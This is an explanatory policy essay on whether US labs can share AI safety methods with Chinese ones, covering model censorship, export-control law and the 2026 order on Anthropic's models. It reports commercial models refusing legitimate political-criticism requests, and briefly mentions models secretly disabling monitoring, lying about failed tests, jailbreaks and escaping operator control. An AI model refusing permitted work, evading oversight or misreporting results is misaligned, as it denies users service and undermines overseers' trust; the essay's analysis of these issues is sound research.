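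The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, then drafted a standard clause. The June 2026 version would have let the government test a model without warning, against benchmarks it did not have to disclose in advance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). On 1 October, the agency issued a clause for immediate use, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

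The order's supporters can reasonably argue that a government should not pay for a tool that distorts history. A Brookings commentary raises the question of what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice. If officials decide which answers are neutral and keep the test secret, a cautious company may train its model to avoid any answer that might displease them. It may also use that model for all its customers, since training a separate one for the government is expensive.

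The American rules are still much narrower than China's. An American company can decline federal contracts and offer the public a model that criticises the president. In China, a public service needs official approval before it launches, and the rules protect the state from criticism.

American models can also apply foreign restrictions that nobody has openly asked them to. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, mostly American, from an address in Australia. It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4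 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and fulfilled all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a capable model does not have to behave this way.

The board could not determine the cause. Training a model to respect the law might lead it to respect censorship laws too, and several refusals did cite laws against insulting a monarch. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable evidence.

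### What foreign methods added to Chinese censorship

The case against sharing is that better alignment techniques make a censor more effective. The strength of that case depends on what China's censors would have done without them. The government had long made internet companies remove forbidden material, so the companies already had keyword lists and experienced staff when chatbots arrived. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that by 2024 the leading Chinese models restricted political answers effectively while staying close behind ChatGPT on other questions.

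Chinese developers have since become good at building these tools themselves. On seven tests of English prompts, Alibaba's largest Qwen3Guard model averaged about 86 out of 100 in both of its modes, compared with 79 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. The score combines the share of unsafe prompts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Alibaba ran the tests itself, but the results make it hard to argue that withholding Llama Guard's successors would leave China without a political filter.

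A government can also change a model's politics without any alignment technique. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 pieces of state-scripted Chinese news. The model then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than before nearly 80 percent of the time. Any laboratory that builds models can do this kind of ordinary training on chosen text.

Still, published methods such as RLHF and good classifiers let a company censor more precisely, so its product stays useful and users notice the censorship less. A keyword filter, by contrast, blocks a history lesson along with a call to protest. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused even to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. China also limits mistaken refusals, which gives companies another reason to censor precisely.

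Future safety methods could help censors more if they make safeguards harder to bypass. A defence that raised DeepSeek-R1-Safe's success rate from 40 to 90 percent would block more attempts to get bomb instructions, but also more attempts by Chinese users to learn about forbidden history. Data filtering raises a similar problem, because users cannot get a model to describe the Tiananmen Square massacre from memory if its training data never mentioned it. China's standard already requires companies to filter their training data, but research on how to do this thoroughly would help censors as well as biosecurity teams.

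### Methods with little political use

Other safety work is almost useless to a censor. A test of whether a model secretly disables its monitoring contains no political rule. A test of dangerous biology measures knowledge that every government wants to keep from terrorists, and it would cover a risk missing from China's list of 31 risks. Honesty tests might even make censorship a little more awkward, because a model trained to give false answers about Liu Xiaobo should do badly on a test that includes such questions.

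Interpretability can help outsiders find censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, used a comparison method to find it in Qwen2.5. But a developer can use related techniques to strengthen refusals. For example, it could censor a model with little effort by adding Wang and colleagues' refusal direction whenever a political subject came up.

Open weights more clearly help outsiders who want to study or remove censorship. Anyone can put thousands of political questions to a downloaded model without the company noticing or closing the account, and can then retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that China censors. Such retraining protects foreign businesses that build on Chinese models, but it does much less for people in China, most of whom use an official service with its filters in place.

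### When obedience is the danger

Even a method with no use in censorship can strengthen a government by making its AI more reliable. Rulers have depended on people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse, as when soldiers will not fire on a crowd. A ruler with perfectly obedient AI systems for surveillance and policing would depend less on human cooperation. Success at alignment would then reduce the risk of accidents while giving more power to whoever is in command.

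This worry applies to the United States as well as China. The March 2026 draft of the General Services Administration's contract clause would have barred AI systems from refusing government work because of a company's own discretionary policies. The agency dropped this provision in June, after industry heavily criticized the whole draft.

Leaving a rival's AI systems unreliable would be a poor way to restrain its government. The government can still use a faulty surveillance model to carry out unjust orders, and some of the model's mistakes send the police to the wrong address. If a system is capable enough to escape its operators' control, it also endangers people in other countries.

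A sender could instead share principles that require a model to refuse some orders, such as an order to help seize power illegally. But the recipient can delete them, and a government that wanted an obedient model would have a strong reason to.

Much therefore depends on how bad the sender thinks a rival's success would be. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most hostile teams gain nothing from making a rival's winning system safer, because they consider a rival's victory as bad as an AI disaster. Someone who would much rather live with a powerful, authoritarian China than with an AI that nobody controls should want the rival's system to be safer. The model also leaves out smaller accidents, such as an agent that attacks foreign hospitals, which even a bitter enemy would want to prevent.

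## What export-control law allows

An American company that wants to share a safety method with a Chinese one must check whether US law permits it. That usually depends more on whether the company makes the method public than on what the method does. Anyone may publish a way to train a safer model, and any Chinese laboratory may then use it, but explaining the method privately to that laboratory can require a licence.

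### Public research and private advice

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to products, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help an adversary. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations, and *Part 734* defines their scope. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Even when the regulations apply, a sender needs a licence only if the item, destination, recipient or use triggers a further rule. Covered items that are not on the department's control list fall into a category called EAR99, and companies can send most of these to China without a licence. An ordinary alignment method would probably fall into this category.

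The regulations do not apply to published information, except for some encryption software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines publishing as making information available to the public without restricting how people pass it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers, intending to make it public if they accept it.

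Fundamental research is exempt from export controls even before it is published. It includes work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published, provided the researchers have not agreed to keep the results secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that a paper intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. A company's research can also qualify, but the exemption ends once the company decides to keep the results secret. University teaching is exempt too, so a Chinese student may learn RLHF in a regular course at an American university.

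These rules make some careful kinds of sharing harder than careless ones. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 prompts that jailbreak most models. The regulations no longer apply if it posts the prompts online, but they may still apply if it gives them only to vetted researchers who promise not to pass them on, because the prompts are then unpublished. They may also apply to a failed training run that a company is willing to describe to a colleague but does not plan to write up.

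US law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens in conversation. These "deemed exports" do not include releases to lawful permanent residents. If a method required a licence for China, an American laboratory would also need one before explaining it to a Chinese engineer in California on a work visa. Few alignment methods are likely to require a licence for China as a whole, so this rule matters more for dangerous biology.

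The Entity List restricts recipients rather than technologies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and several related companies because their AI research was helping to modernise China's military, according to a notice in the Federal Register. They need a licence for everything subject to the regulations, even EAR99 items, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, for developing large models and chips for defence (Federal Register, 2025). The academy also needs a licence for everything subject to the regulations.

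### Control of model weights

The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in January 2025, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training took more than 10^26 operations, about twice as many as the most advanced models had used at the time. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for recipients based in 18 countries and territories. By default, BIS would have refused licences for all other recipients, including those in China.

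The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the limit would have risen as open models improved. If a company retrained an open model and kept the result private, the new model would have been controlled only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the total. For example, if the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company added 10^24 of safety training, the addition would have been about half a percent of the total, and the rule would not have applied.

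On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule and would replace it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The rule's provision on foreign-made weights was still in the regulations on 7 April 2026, although commentators often describe the rule as rescinded. The law firm Pillsbury describes the rescission as planned and says companies have to judge the risk themselves.

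On the same day, BIS published guidance that could matter more for alignment advice. BIS warned that Americans may need a licence to give "any support" to the training of AI models for Chinese companies if they know the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This restriction applies to what a person does, so someone who relies only on public information may still need a licence.

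### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

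Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The order therefore did not depend on the unenforced rule about weights.

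The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. BIS had often sent companies private notices of this kind, known as "is informed" letters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) finds the breadth of this one unprecedented. Earlier letters had mostly restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers.

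Four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps in section 4817 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that "is informed" letters do not need the interdepartmental review that licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026). His answer applies better to section 744.22 than to section 4817, which the members had asked about.

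Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

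### Whether using a model exports it

The letters show that the department treated access as an export. In the second letter, Lutnick explained the change by saying that safeguards now allowed trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. These partners were to use the model without receiving its weights. But the letters do not prove that the law gives the department the power to control access in this way.

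Lawyers agree most about applying export controls to model weights, since sending weights abroad looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the cleanest fit for export law. Controls on weights would not apply to ordinary users of Claude, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but they would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best able to fix a fault in the model's safeguards.

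The lawyers are more divided about the text a model produces. Rozenshtein thinks that instructions for a cyberattack could count as technology if the regulations already control the tools involved. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers such outputs. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers, and each produced information that would probably fall under US controls on military technology. The answers may not count as published, even if the model learned from public sources, because it can combine them into something new for a single user. On this view, the developer is the exporter and could be liable even if the user jailbroke the model.

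Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. His order therefore seems to depend on the broadest theory, that any use of a model by a foreigner exports it. The essay questions that theory because the regulations require a "release" that reveals the technology, and a user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations let companies give foreigners in the United States object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

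The case against the broad theory looks stronger. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it. No court has decided the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

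If access counts as an export, the department could require a licence before a Chinese scientist tests an American model for dangerous behaviour, even through an ordinary paid account.

### China's draft list

China may also restrict what its laboratories share. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the export ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government functions or critical infrastructure. Companies would need permission to export other important large models.

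No entry described in the press specifically covers alignment or safety testing. The closest ones in Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) are AI that generates and alters malicious code and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Both entries could cover tools for testing a model's hacking ability. The entry for core language-model technologies might also include an unpublished post-training method, whether it was meant for safety or performance.

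The proposal does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. But the commerce ministry also said that exports of open-source technology could qualify for easier treatment, such as automatic licensing, which suggests that some of them need a licence. Weights already online probably need no licence, while a company may have to apply for one before releasing new weights that contain restricted technology.

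China took almost the opposite position from Lutnick's on remote access. Using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as an export, though installing it on a customer's computers abroad could. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas. It also reports that in July Chinese authorities discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, so the position may not last.

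Public comment closed on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies with the ministry, including transfers already under way on 16 October. A Chinese laboratory that licenses an unpublished method to an American one should therefore check the draft list now.

### Six transfers

The table applies the US rules to six ways in which an American sender might help a Chinese recipient.

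| Transfer | Free | May need a licence | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public paper | The paper, and drafts for co-authors and reviewers | Controlled material supplied for the research | Very little |
| Public code repository | Code that anyone may download and pass on | Private additions, some encryption software | How far a sender may limit access |
| Open weights | Weights already posted | Weights not yet posted, if BIS orders it | Whether BIS could block a release |
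| Unpublished method emailed to Beijing | Research the sender intends to publish | Proprietary methods for listed recipients, help with military models | When advice becomes "support" |
| Joint testing with a listed institute | Tests of its public weights, public software | Private questions, code and methods | Online access to an American model |
| Details of a bioweapons evaluation | Public information, probably bare scores | Methods for making dangerous pathogens or toxins | Whether the test itself breaks the rules |

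Export-control law allows anyone, including Z.ai, to read Google's public paper on the penalty the company accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. An American researcher could also have sent a draft to a co-author at the Beijing Academy, provided both intended to publish it. But if the co-author asks about settings that Google keeps secret, answering would be a separate transfer that this protection doesn't cover.

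**A public code repository.** A Chinese laboratory may download Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing a model's behaviour, because Anthropic has published it. The exclusion for published material would not cover a private set of scenarios that Anthropic sent to the same laboratory. The scenarios would probably be EAR99, so an unlisted company could usually receive them without a licence, but a listed company would need one. The rule is less clear for a repository that anyone may join after accepting conditions, because some conditions limit further sharing.

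**Open weights.** OpenAI's gpt-oss models are public, and the January 2025 rule would not have restricted them. The difficult period is just before a release, when the weights are still private and the regulations can apply, because any order against open weights would have to come before they were posted. Under the government's voluntary system, a developer can show officials a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with that system.

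Suppose an American laboratory has an unpublished training step that halves how often a model lies about failed tests. It probably needs no licence to email the instructions to an unlisted Chinese company. It probably does need one to email them to Z.ai, which is listed, and BIS would presumably refuse. If the laboratory really plans to publish the work, neither email should need a licence. Posting the method publicly and sending a link is safest, but that also gives the method to every other competitor.

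Follow-up help is riskier than the email. An American engineer who spends a month improving a Chinese company's training may be giving "support", and would need to know whether the model was meant for military intelligence. Many Chinese companies sell to both civilian and government customers, so this may be hard to know.

**Joint testing with a listed institute.** The US government has tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights, without sending anything to the company. The Beijing Academy and an American institute could do the same with each other's public models, using public software and exchanging only scores. The American side would probably need a licence to share its private test questions. The partners should also check who owns whom. The regulations extend some Entity List rules to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and BIS suspended that provision only until 9 November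 2026.

Work on public standards may allow more. Since 2024 the regulations have excluded EAR99 software and technology released to develop a standard, if the participants intend to publish the standard. The exclusion also covers procedures for checking whether a product meets the standard. An American institute could therefore probably work with a listed one on a public standard for testing whether agents stay within their permissions. China's draft also offers easier treatment for international standard-setting and some joint research. But neither provision settles whether the American partner could let the Beijing Academy run the test on Claude through an account.

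**Sharing the details of a bioweapons evaluation** is the transfer with the clearest legal danger. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025) that the regulations cover proprietary information about how to produce pathogens such as Nipah virus and toxins such as ricin. The prompts, answers and jailbreak notes from a test of whether a model can help make these agents may contain such information. BIS requires no licence to send some of this information to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, but China is not a member.

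A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers agents modified for military use. These rules require the State Department's permission for almost any transfer to a foreigner, even one from an allied country, and the United States has an arms embargo on China. A bare result, such as "the model passed four of ten tasks", would probably be unrestricted because nobody can use it to make anything. The two countries could also compare the thresholds at which they would delay a release.

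American testers face some uncertainty even if they share nothing. The regulations forbid Americans to do anything they know may assist the design of a biological weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that persuading a model to describe one should not count if the purpose is to prevent misuse. BIS has not said so explicitly, and they worry that the threat of prison could discourage researchers from testing thoroughly.

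### Proposals for a safety exemption

Bloomfield and colleagues want two changes to the law on biological tests. First, BIS and the State Department would confirm that genuine safety evaluations do not break the rule on assisting weapons, and would answer licence requests faster. Second, the agencies would create an exemption for approved organisations that work with foreign experts. It might require staff screening, records the government could inspect, and regular audits. In October 2025, OpenAI similarly asked the White House for general permission to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

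The case for this exemption is strong because a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A laboratory may then leave out a British or Canadian specialist, or test less. But it would do little for cooperation with China. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting the exemption to people from low-risk countries, and American auditors could hardly inspect the records of a laboratory in Beijing.

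An exemption that included rivals would have to be much narrower. It could cover incident reports, testing procedures and explanations of failed safeguards, but not weights, training code or anything about weapons. The exclusion for published standards is a useful model because it depends on the type of item and the purpose of the exchange, not on whether the partner is friendly. It also requires that the partners intend to publish the result, which lets outsiders see what they were working on.

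The main objection to a safety exemption is that "safety" is easy to claim, because many safety methods, such as RLHF, also make a product more useful. Some companies would describe ordinary product work as alignment if they could decide for themselves what qualified. Officials could decide instead, but they would need to understand methods that change every few months. An official could also argue that the exemption is unnecessary, since a company confident that a method is harmless can publish it.

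That last argument holds for most methods but not all. Some information, such as a new jailbreak that works on both countries' models, is safe to give to a competent laboratory but unsafe to post online. Warning only the developers would let them fix the flaw before criminals learned of it. For such cases, BIS could issue a licence that lasts several years and names the recipients and the kinds of information. This would not require a new exemption, but BIS would still have to overcome its own presumption of denial for companies like Z.ai.

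How much BIS should allow also depends on what it is trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on anything sensitive from controls only on what would give an adversary something new. The narrower controls would leave most alignment methods uncontrolled, because Chinese laboratories already have close equivalents. But officials would need to know what those laboratories can do, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have enough technical skill to judge this at the frontier. The broader controls are easier to administer, and they have a reasonable defence, since a government that waits for proof of harm cannot take the technology back.
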